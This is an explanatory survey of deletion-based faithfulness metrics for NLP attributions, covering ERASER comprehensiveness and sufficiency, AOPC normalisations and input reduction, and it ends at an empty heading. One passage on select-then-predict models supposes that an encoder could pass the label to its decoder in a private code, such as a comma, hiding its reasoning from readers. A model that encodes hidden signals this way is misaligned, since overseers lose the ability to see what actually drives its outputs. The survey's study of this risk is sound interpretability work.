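# Deletion-based faithfulness metrics for text attributions and the out-of-distribution problem

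## Token attributions, faithfulness and deletion tests

A token attribution is a set of scores that estimate how much each token (a word or a piece of a word) in the input text mattered to one prediction of a language-processing model. Papers also use the terms importance measure, feature importance and saliency. Researchers use attributions because they can learn little from inspecting a neural network's weights directly. Attributions can be wrong, and researchers usually check them with a deletion test, in which they remove or hide the highest-scoring tokens, run the model again, and measure how much the prediction changes. Researchers have asked almost since the test was introduced whether the prediction changes because evidence was lost or only because the altered text is unusual.

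### A classifier and a seven-word review

The models under test are mostly text classifiers, which assign a text to one class out of a fixed set. A neural classifier starts from a vector for each token, called its embedding. For a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, used vectors of 300 numbers per word. Further layers combine the vectors into one raw score $x_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

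$$p_k = \frac{\exp(x_k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(x_{k'})}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. More recent classifiers such as BERT use the Transformer architecture. Its attention layers pass information between positions, so the vector at each position soon describes the word and its surroundings.

The film review sentence "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" has a negative label in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of review sentences with sentiment labels. Suppose a binary sentiment classifier gives the negative class a probability of 0.90 (an invented figure). An attribution for this prediction consists of seven numbers, one per word, and there are many ways to compute them.

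### Where the scores come from

Attention weights are the source of attributions that needs the least extra computation, because the model already computes them. Each weight sets how much the vector at one position contributes to a weighted sum. However, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) explain in *ERASER* that the weights usually apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. A high weight at the position of "routine" may therefore be partly due to "mostly".

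The gradient method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each token's embedding, which is how fast the output would change if the embedding shifted slightly. This derivative has as many entries as the embedding, so researchers have to reduce it to one number per token. Arras and colleagues used the squared length of the gradient vector, which is never negative. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) instead sums the entries, so a token can also count against the prediction.

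Input times gradient multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding, then sums the products. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to the way practitioners multiply coefficients by feature values in a linear model. The paper also shows that gradients can give a variable no credit for a change in output that it alone produced. If a function of one variable rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat, its gradient at $x=2$ is zero.

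Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For dimension $i$ of a model $F$ the score is

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

and the scores of all dimensions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In the example of the flat function, with a baseline of 0, the variable now receives the full score of 1. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline of all-zero embeddings, while Hase and colleagues used a row of mask tokens, the placeholder that BERT's pretraining puts in the place of hidden words.

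*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME deletes random subsets of the words, records the classifier's probability for each shortened text, and fits a linear model to the results. The fit gives more weight to texts closer to the original and limits how many words the linear model can use. Each word's fitted coefficient is its attribution.

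Leave-one-out is simpler still. It erases each word in turn, runs the model without it, and records the change. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to a recurrent network on the review above and found a score of −0.72 for "pleasing". In their tables, a negative score means the network did better on the correct label without the word, which makes sense for a word of praise in an unfavourable review.

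### Faithful or merely convincing

These methods often disagree. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) cites two earlier studies that found little correlation between attention, gradient and leave-one-out scores. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* largely to warn against preferring whichever attribution looks most sensible. They separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An attribution that ranks "routine" highest is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network relied almost entirely on "effort", which it may have learned tends to occur in lukewarm reviews.

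An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one of its predictions, LIME picked out words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words are unrelated to atheism, but "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the explanation is probably close to what the classifier had learned. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model arrived at it.

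An attribution for a trained network cannot be checked against a known correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. For the same reason, annotators cannot supply the correct answers. They can mark the words that justify a label, and DeYoung and colleagues assembled several datasets with such marks, called rationales, but agreement with rationales measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

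Checking whether people work better with explanations doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show what the model used. Researchers can also build artificial tasks in which they know the true explanation, but Madsen and colleagues object that findings from models trained on those tasks may not carry over to the model a researcher wants to explain.

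The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from the model's own behaviour. An attribution is a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, and one can test it by removing those parts.

### Taking the important parts away

The test in its present form comes from work on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective way to compare heatmaps, the image counterpart of token attributions. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by their heatmap scores, and overwrote them with random pixel values from the most relevant downwards. After each step they recorded the classifier's score $f$ for the class that it had originally predicted. A good ranking should make the score fall early and steeply, and the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) sums this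 up in one number:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ squares, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A larger value is better.

Almost any classifier loses confidence as its input is removed, so a falling curve is weak evidence that the ranking is good. Samek and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure with the squares in random order and reported each method's result relative to that baseline. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and overwrote 100 squares in each image (15.7% of the image). Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer while keeping its total constant, scored best. Gradient heatmaps did worse than random order on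 one of the collections, but their curve would still have fallen, so without the baseline a reader might have taken it for a success.

Arras and colleagues brought the procedure to text, where "deleting" a word meant setting its embedding to zero. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, then ran a fuller version on three convolutional networks. They removed up to 50 words from each of 4,963 newsgroup posts of at least 100 tokens and tracked classification accuracy, using the average of ten random-deletion runs as a baseline. On posts that the networks had classified correctly, accuracy fell fastest when the words with the highest relevance-propagation scores were removed first, and next fastest with gradient scores. On misclassified posts, they instead removed the words with the lowest scores for the true class. Removing words by relevance propagation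 raised accuracy, since its negative scores mark evidence against a class, but removing them by gradient score had less effect than random deletion. The gradient scores were squared, so a score near zero marks a word that hardly matters either way, not one that caused the error. The same attribution method can therefore pass a test that deletes the highest-scored words and fail one that deletes the lowest-scored.

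The three networks in those results had nearly the same accuracy, about 80%, but differed in whether their filters covered one, two or three consecutive words. Deleting the most relevant words reduced accuracy faster in the networks with wider filters. Arras and colleagues suppose that deleting words made their neighbours harder for the classifier to interpret. If so, part of the measured drop came from the deletions' effect on the remaining words.

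Later work has kept the basic comparison. Madsen and colleagues state that if tokens are truly important, masking them should reduce the model's performance more than masking random tokens. The reverse test keeps only the top-scored tokens, and the prediction should remain the same. DeYoung and colleagues defined a score for each test, comprehensiveness for removing the tokens and sufficiency for keeping only them.

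Both directions assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. In language, this is often false. If "mostly" and "routine" would each be enough to keep the review negative, removing either one alone changes little, so leave-one-out will give both a low score, even though removing them together may change a great deal.

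### What goes in the gap

A deletion test also needs a rule for what replaces a removed token, called a replacement function. Samek and colleagues had already faced this problem with images. They wanted a replacement that would destroy the information in a region while keeping the image close to the network's training data, but these aims conflicted. Blurring a region kept some of its local structure, but the networks could still recognise the image. Random pixel values removed the information but looked nothing like part of a photograph.

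For text, Hase and colleagues compare five replacement functions. If the word to remove from the example is "routine", the classifier receives the following:

- Nothing in its place: the six words "an intermittently pleasing but mostly effort", with "effort" moved up one position.
- A mask token: seven tokens, with the pretraining placeholder between "mostly" and "effort".
- A zero vector: seven positions, the sixth of which has an embedding made up entirely of zeros.
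- A blocked attention position: all seven words, but with the attention mask at "routine" set to 0, so that no other position can draw on it.
- Another word: several complete sentences in which a language model has filled the gap, perhaps with "forgettable" or "solid", and whose predictions count in proportion to how likely each filling is.

The choice of replacement function matters because the attribution determines only which tokens to remove. Two researchers who test the same scores on the same model with different replacement functions give the model different inputs and may get different results.

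Most of these inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD) for the model. Hase and colleagues define an input as OOD if it does not come from the data distribution used to train the model, or to fine-tune it if a pretrained model has been trained further on a particular task. The ordinary reviews used to fine-tune a sentiment classifier contain no mask tokens or zero vectors, and hardly any read "but mostly effort". The same is true of the shortened texts that LIME and leave-one-out use to compute their scores, so the problem can affect an attribution before anyone tests it.

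In a deletion test, the probability may fall because the evidence was removed or because the altered input is unusual, and the test does not separate the two causes. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to the image version in 2017, noting that a score might drop simply because the training data contained nothing like the altered image.

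## Comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the ERASER benchmark

ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) is a benchmark of several datasets in one format with a common set of scores. DeYoung and colleagues built it because researchers had been testing explanations on different data with different measures, so their results were hard to compare. Its two faithfulness scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are still in use, although DeYoung and colleagues presented them as a first attempt. They called the measurement of faithfulness "an open question" and published the test sets partly for that reason.

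### Seven datasets with human rationales

The last column of the table gives the share of the training text that annotators marked as rationales.

| Dataset | Task | Tokens per text | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 6.6% |
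| Movie Reviews | Tell positive from negative reviews | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Decide whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Pick one of five answers to a commonsense question | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 16 | 27.3% |

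The marked passages are enough to justify the label, but in some datasets they leave out further evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators mark all the evidence in part of the data. These annotators marked 19.1% of the text in 50 film reviews from the validation set, while the original annotations cover 7.5% of the text in that set.

### From a ranking to a score

Let $m(x_i)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to class $j$ for text $x_i$, where $j$ is the class the model predicted for the full text. Let $r_i$ be the rationale and $x_i \setminus r_i$ the text without it. Then

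$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x_i)_j - m(x_i \setminus r_i)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x_i)_j - m(r_i)_j$$

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability of the model's prediction, and low sufficiency, because the rationale alone gives nearly the same probability as the full input. Neither score depends on whether the prediction was correct.

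A rationale can do well on one score and badly on the other. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of an abusive Wikipedia comment with two insults, of which the annotator marked only one. The model predicted a personal attack from the marked insult alone, so the rationale was fully sufficient. Removing that insult lowered the probability by just 0.001 because the other one was still there.

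Researchers must turn an attribution into a rationale before using these formulas. In ERASER, the rationale is the $k_d$ highest-scored tokens, where $k_d$ is the average length of the human rationales in dataset $d$. For film reviews, this is about 70 of 774 tokens. The cut-off therefore depends on how much the annotators marked, which may be unrelated to how many words the model used. If $k_d$ had come from the exhaustive annotations, it would have been more than twice as large, and the same attribution would have received a different score.

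DeYoung and colleagues also average over several cut-offs, following the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) that Samek and colleagues used for images. They delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn. If $r_{ik}$ contains the tokens of the first $k$ bins, the drop after their deletion is $d_k = m(x_i)_j - m(x_i \setminus r_{ik})_j$. With five bins, the aggregate comprehensiveness is

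$$\frac{1}{5+1}\sum_{k=0}^{5} d_k$$

Suppose a classifier gives a 200-word review a probability of 0.90 for the negative class. Deleting the 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 highest-ranked words lowers that probability to 0.88, 0.80, 0.62, 0.50 and 0.45. The drops of 0.02, 0.10, 0.28, 0.40 and 0.45 sum to 1.25. The formula divides this sum by six because it also counts $k=0$, where no words have been deleted and the drop is zero. The score is 1.25/6, or about 0.21.

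Dividing by five would give 0.25. ferret, a software library for evaluating explanations, averages over only the actual deletions and skips any that would remove the same tokens as the one before. Such repeats are common in short texts. For example, 1% and 5% of a 16-token sentence pair are both less than one token. For sufficiency, DeYoung and colleagues say only that the definition is analogous. Taken literally, this means that the term for $k=0$ compares the full text with an empty one, and this difference is usually well above zero.

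Later papers have changed other details. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which examines how removing attention layers from a large language model affects the faithfulness of its explanations, uses the top 10% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) masks one to five tokens in short texts and 1% to 5% of the tokens in long ones. It takes differences between log-probabilities, so a fall in probability from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.90 to 0.45. Comprehensiveness figures from two papers are comparable only if the cut-offs, the averaging and the replacement function all match.

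### The baseline results

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, gradients and LIME on one classifier per dataset. Each classifier passed BERT's token vectors through a recurrent network and an attention layer. For Evidence Inference and BoolQ, whose texts were too long for BERT, they used fixed word vectors instead. They also scored random orderings, averaged over ten runs. Each cell below gives the AOPC version of comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better).

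| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
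| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME and 0.129 for attention, both clearly above the 0.058 for random scores. On FEVER, comprehensiveness was 0.037 for attention and 0.034 for random scores, and sufficiency was identical, so there is almost no reason to prefer attention to random scores on that dataset based on these metrics.

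LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores in every dataset except Evidence Inference, where gradients did better. These scores may overstate LIME's faithfulness, because LIME relies on deletions just as the metrics do. If the model reacts to shortened texts because they are unusual, LIME's coefficients already reflect part of that reaction, while attention weights and gradients are computed from the intact text.

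Attention agreed best with the human annotations on film reviews and four other datasets. DeYoung and colleagues measured this agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when an attribution ranks the tokens the annotators marked first. On film reviews, attention reached 0.417, LIME 0.280 and random scores 0.259. LIME had better deletion scores than attention on the other four datasets except Evidence Inference, where the two had nearly the same comprehensiveness. This fits the earlier finding, which DeYoung and colleagues cite, that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

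Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank attribution methods differently. On five of the seven datasets, gradients score better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, although the sufficiency gaps are at most 0.015. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats such conflicts as a general problem. It covers these two scores and a third, infidelity, which measures how well an attribution approximates the changes in a model's output.

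On e-SNLI, attention scores worse than random orderings on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487) but slightly better on comprehensiveness. These scores are compatible with two explanations. Attention may have ranked some useless tokens highly. Alternatively, because the sentence pairs have 16 tokens, the sufficiency test leaves only a few words at most cut-offs, and a classifier trained on whole sentences could respond to such fragments in ways that have little to do with the evidence they contain.

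### When the score is negative

A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in its prediction after the rationale was removed. DeYoung and colleagues consider this counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. It can happen when an attribution picks out words that are evidence against the predicted class. Attention's score of −0.002 on Evidence Inference is so close to zero that it hardly needs an explanation, especially since random orderings scored −0.001.

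Negative sufficiency scores are more common in the table, and larger in magnitude. LIME's −0.154 on BoolQ means that the classifier gave its predicted class a probability 0.154 higher, on average, when it had only the selected tokens. One benign explanation is that the remaining text contained evidence for another class, which a rationale made up of favourable words leaves out. Because ERASER treats lower sufficiency as better, it ranks such a rationale above one that reproduces the original probability exactly, even though a rationale that makes the model more confident does not reproduce its behaviour on the full text. The documentation in ferret's code marks lower sufficiency as better and allows values down to −1, but lists 0 as the best value.

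On Evidence Inference, even random tokens have a sufficiency of −0.026. The classifier there is weak, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.429 on a three-way task. DeYoung and colleagues observe that models that perform poorly on a task also tend to order tokens poorly, with only marginal differences between the methods.

### Models that select their own evidence

ERASER also includes models that make a hard selection, in which an encoder extracts some of the text and a decoder predicts the label from the extract alone. In some of these models, the encoder and decoder learn together. In others, which DeYoung and colleagues call pipelines, the encoder first learns to find the human rationales, and the decoder then learns to classify from rationales only.

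DeYoung and colleagues regard the extracts as "inherently faithful" because the decoder received nothing else as input. They therefore reported only accuracy and agreement with the annotators, not comprehensiveness or sufficiency. A pipeline of two BERT models reached a token-level F1 score of 0.812 for overlap with the human rationales on FEVER, but only 0.145 on film reviews.

There is a good argument for leaving sufficiency out here. Giving the extract straight to the decoder leaves its input unchanged, so the probability cannot change and the score is zero whatever the extract contains. The decoder was also trained on extracts, so an extract is not unusual for it the way a shortened review is for an ordinary classifier.

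However, this guarantee covers only the decoder. The encoder processes the whole text, and the extract does not explain why the encoder selected those words. DeYoung and colleagues note in a footnote that their view assumes the encoder and decoder are independent. An encoder trained jointly with its decoder could in principle predict the label itself and pass it to the decoder in a private code, for instance by extracting a comma for every negative review. The decoder would then use exactly what was extracted, but a reader would learn nothing about the review from the comma.

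### Dividing by the effect of an empty text

A drop of 0.19 on one model is hard to compare with a drop of 0.25 on another, because models differ in how much their outputs change when any text is removed. The random orderings in ERASER give a reference point within one model, but they don't put two models on a common scale.

Carton and colleagues used human rationales, which stay the same whichever model one evaluates, to demonstrate the problem. They tested four kinds of model on six datasets, four of them from ERASER. The models were logistic regression, random forests, a recurrent network and RoBERTa, a Transformer similar to BERT. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but on five of the six datasets the human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests. Comprehensiveness, by contrast, tended to be higher for the stronger models. A researcher comparing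 explanations across these models could therefore favour the weaker or the stronger ones depending on which score they used.

Part of the difference comes from the class a model predicts without evidence. Carton and colleagues quote a harmless Wikipedia comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", from a dataset where annotators marked only personal attacks, so the comment's rationale was empty. The model also predicted "no attack" for empty text. The empty rationale therefore scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency and 0 for comprehensiveness.

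Their remedy is to measure each drop relative to the drop caused by deleting everything. They first redefine the two scores so that both lie between 0 and 1 and higher is better. Let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted class and $\alpha$ a mask with a 1 for each rationale token and a 0 for every other token. Then

$$\text{Suff}(x,\hat{y},\alpha) = 1 - \max(0,\; p(\hat{y}|x) - p(\hat{y}|x,\alpha))$$

$$\text{Comp}(x,\hat{y},\alpha) = \max(0,\; p(\hat{y}|x) - p(\hat{y}|x,1-\alpha))$$

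The maximum turns every negative drop into zero. Carton and colleagues compared these versions with ERASER's and found that this made little practical difference. The null difference is the drop from the full text to the empty one:

$$\text{NullDiff}(x,\hat{y}) = \max(0,\; p(\hat{y}|x) - p(\hat{y}|x,0))$$

and the normalised scores are

$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{\text{Suff}(x,\hat{y},\alpha) - \text{Suff}(x,\hat{y},0)}{1 - \text{Suff}(x,\hat{y},0)}, \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{\text{Comp}(x,\hat{y},\alpha)}{\text{Comp}(x,\hat{y},1)}$$

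again clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Both denominators equal the null difference. NormComp is therefore the share of the null difference that disappears with the rationale, and NormSuff is one minus the share that is lost when only the rationale remains.

Suppose two models both predict a review's label with probability 0.90, which falls to 0.82 when the rationale is removed. Both have a comprehensiveness of 0.08. If the first model gives that label a probability of 0.80 on an empty text, its null difference is 0.10 and its normalised score is 0.8. If the second gives it 0.30, its null difference is 0.60 and its normalised score is about 0.13. Removing the rationale therefore reverses most of the increase over the empty text for the first model, but little of it for the second.

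After normalisation, weaker models no longer tended to show better sufficiency. Scores for the "no attack" class fell to barely above those of an empty rationale, as they should. On FEVER, raw comprehensiveness had been higher for refuted claims than for supported ones. Normalisation closed this gap, so Carton and colleagues attribute it to the model's bias, but similar gaps on Movie Reviews and MultiRC remained.

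The correction becomes unstable when the null difference is small. Logistic regression still scored very high on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank because it often gave probabilities of only 0.5 to 0.7, and dividing by a small null difference enlarged every drop. If a model is as confident on the empty text as on the full one, the denominator is zero. Normalised scores for RoBERTa also kept fluctuating during training after its accuracy had stabilised, so two versions of the same network can be equally accurate but differ in apparent faithfulness. Carton and colleagues still advise care when comparing scores across models.

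The division also doesn't separate the effect of lost evidence from that of unfamiliar input. Carton and colleagues raised this problem themselves and trained RoBERTa on human rationales alone. On rationale-only text, this model was more accurate than one trained on full texts for four of the six datasets, and significantly so for e-SNLI. The unfamiliar format may therefore have caused part of the original loss on e-SNLI. But the e-SNLI rationales also partly reveal the label. For neutral pairs, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence, and they marked about 16% of the tokens, compared with close to 40% for entailment pairs. A model trained on rationales could learn to use that pattern.

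### Finding the best and worst possible scores

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, argue that the lowest and highest possible scores vary between models. They delete all $N$ tokens of a text one by one, starting with the highest-scored token for comprehensiveness and the lowest-scored for sufficiency, and average the drops over the $N$ steps. Both scores are then AOPC values for different deletion orders, so they always lie between the lowest and highest AOPC that any order gives.

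They illustrate this with two linear models that take four features, each equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1.0, and the coefficients are the correct attributions. Deleting the features of $f_1$ one by one, most important first, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Sufficiency, where lower is better, also favours $f_2$, at 0.35 against 0.50 for $f_1$. The explanations are equally faithful, and $f_2$ scores better only because it relies mostly on one feature.

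Interactions between features also change the limits. When either of two features is enough for their full contribution to a model's output, deleting one has no effect until the other is deleted too. When both are required, deleting one removes the whole contribution. Edin and colleagues built a model of each kind with the same weights, 0.7 for one pair of features and 0.3 for the other. The highest possible comprehensiveness was 0.6 for the model in which either feature of a pair was enough and 0.925 for the model that required both.

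Carton's null difference would not correct any of this. All four toy models output 1 for the full input and 0 for the empty one, so their null differences are the same. Edin and colleagues instead rescale each score by its own limits for the given model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC}(f,x,r) = \frac{\text{AOPC}(f,x,r) - \text{AOPC}_{\downarrow}(f,x)}{\text{AOPC}_{\uparrow}(f,x) - \text{AOPC}_{\downarrow}(f,x)}$$

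Here $r$ is the deletion order, and the arrows mark the lowest and highest AOPC that any order can reach. (The paper's printed equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lower limit, which gives the intended scale from 0 to 1.) The correct attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both receive a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

Finding the exact limits requires trying all $N!$ orders, which Edin and colleagues did only for texts of up to 12 words. For longer texts they used beam search, which extends the orders one token at a time and keeps only the $B$ most extreme at each step. This takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model, compared with $N$ for the plain score. With BERT and $B=5$, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on a fast graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. For models trained on AG-News, a collection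 of news texts, the limits did not stabilize until $B=1000$.

The limits did vary in trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues counted eleven published studies that compared unnormalised scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues, and suggest that such findings may need re-evaluation.

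How much the rankings change depends on the data. Edin and colleagues tested twelve models and eight attribution methods. They used Kendall's coefficient to compare the rankings before and after normalisation. The coefficient is 1 when the two orders are identical and falls as more pairs change places.

| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness / sufficiency | Ranking of attribution methods: comprehensiveness / sufficiency |
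|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 / 0.47 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.83 |

On the three collections of reviews (the first three rows), normalisation changed the ranking of models considerably for sufficiency but only slightly for comprehensiveness. The lowest coefficient, 0.25 on AG-News, is for a task on which only three of the twelve models were trained. Normalisation mostly preserved the order of attribution methods within a model, so a researcher comparing LIME with attention on one classifier can usually skip it. Large differences between models also remained. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT model trained on film reviews, but 0.44 on the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues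 suspect that RoBERTa departs further from the simplifying assumptions of the attribution methods, though they did not test this.

A score's name does not reliably indicate how it is normalised. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a "normalized AOPC" for features that an explainer extracts inside a language model. It divides by the difference between the model's output with all of these features in place and with all of them set to zero, leaving the prompt intact. This is close to Carton's method and involves no search for limits.

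Neither kind of normalisation removes the out-of-distribution problem. Carton's scores depend on the model's output for an empty text, which is very unlike the training data. In Normalized AOPC, the outputs for the intact and fully masked texts appear in every term and cancel out in the subtraction, so the score depends entirely on the outputs for partly masked texts. The upper limit also comes from searching for the deletions that lower the output most, and some of these may lower it because the text they leave is unlike the training data.

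GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced its deleted tokens with the end-of-text marker. On SNLI, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar, so it made little difference whether they deleted the most or the least important tokens first. They suspect that end-of-text markers in the middle of a sentence quickly take the input out of distribution and change the output even when the deleted words were unimportant.

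## Input reduction and the out-of-distribution objection

An unusual input does not always lower a model's confidence. A question-answering model can keep its answer, and even give it a higher probability, after nearly every word of the question is deleted. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found many such cases using input reduction, which deletes the least important words one at a time as long as the prediction stays the same. If importance scores identify the words a model relies on, those words should be the last left.

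### Reducing a question to one word

Input reduction starts from the leave-one-out score. If $y$ is the label that the model predicted for the text $x$, the importance of the word $x_i$ is

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

where $f$ is the model's probability and $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word. The exact score takes one run of the model per word, so Feng and colleagues approximated it with input times gradient, which in their experiments selected the same words for removal. The procedure then repeats three steps:

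1. Score every word that is still in the text.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shortened text. If the prediction is unchanged, return to step 1. Otherwise, stop and keep the last text that gave the original prediction.

They added a beam search of width five to find the shortest possible fragments. The search follows several deletion orders at once and can remove any of the few lowest-scored words.

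They tested three tasks, each with two inputs, and removed words from only one of the inputs. In SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, they shortened the question. In SNLI, the dataset behind ERASER's e-SNLI, they shortened the second sentence of each pair (the hypothesis). In VQA, where the model answers a question about an image, they shortened the question.

| Task | Original | Reduced | Mean length after reduction |
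|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | What did Tesla spend Astor's money on? | did | 2.27 |
| SNLI | Two man is dancing on the street | dancing | 1.50 |
| VQA | What color is the flower? | flower? | 2.30 |

Before reduction, SQuAD questions averaged about 11.5 tokens and SNLI hypotheses about 8. After reduction, average confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

In the SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, which Tesla spent on his Colorado Springs experiments. The model answered correctly with confidence 0.78 when given the full question and 0.91 when given only "did". In the SNLI example, the first sentence describes a man and a woman dancing in the street. It plainly entails "dancing", but the model still predicted a contradiction, though its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706.

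Feng and colleagues show every step of the reduction for another question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The paragraph names two teams that practised in different places. The reduction removed "Broncos" first, so readers could no longer tell which team the question was about. Yet the model's confidence in the start and end of its answer changed only from 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.92 and 0.88. Both values stayed near 0.9 as the question shrank to "Where did practice Super ?" and dropped to 0.40 and 0.50 when "Where" was also removed.

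Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group saw the originals and another saw the fragments. In a further test, workers saw the original with two shortened versions, one produced by input reduction and one cut to the same number of words by random deletion, and chose which they preferred.

| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
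|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The model's accuracy on the fragments was 100% by construction. People did much worse on the fragments than on the originals, except on the neutral pairs, perhaps because they tend to answer "neutral" when a fragment contains little information. The workers did not clearly prefer the fragments to the words left after random deletion, except on VQA.

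### How the fragments score

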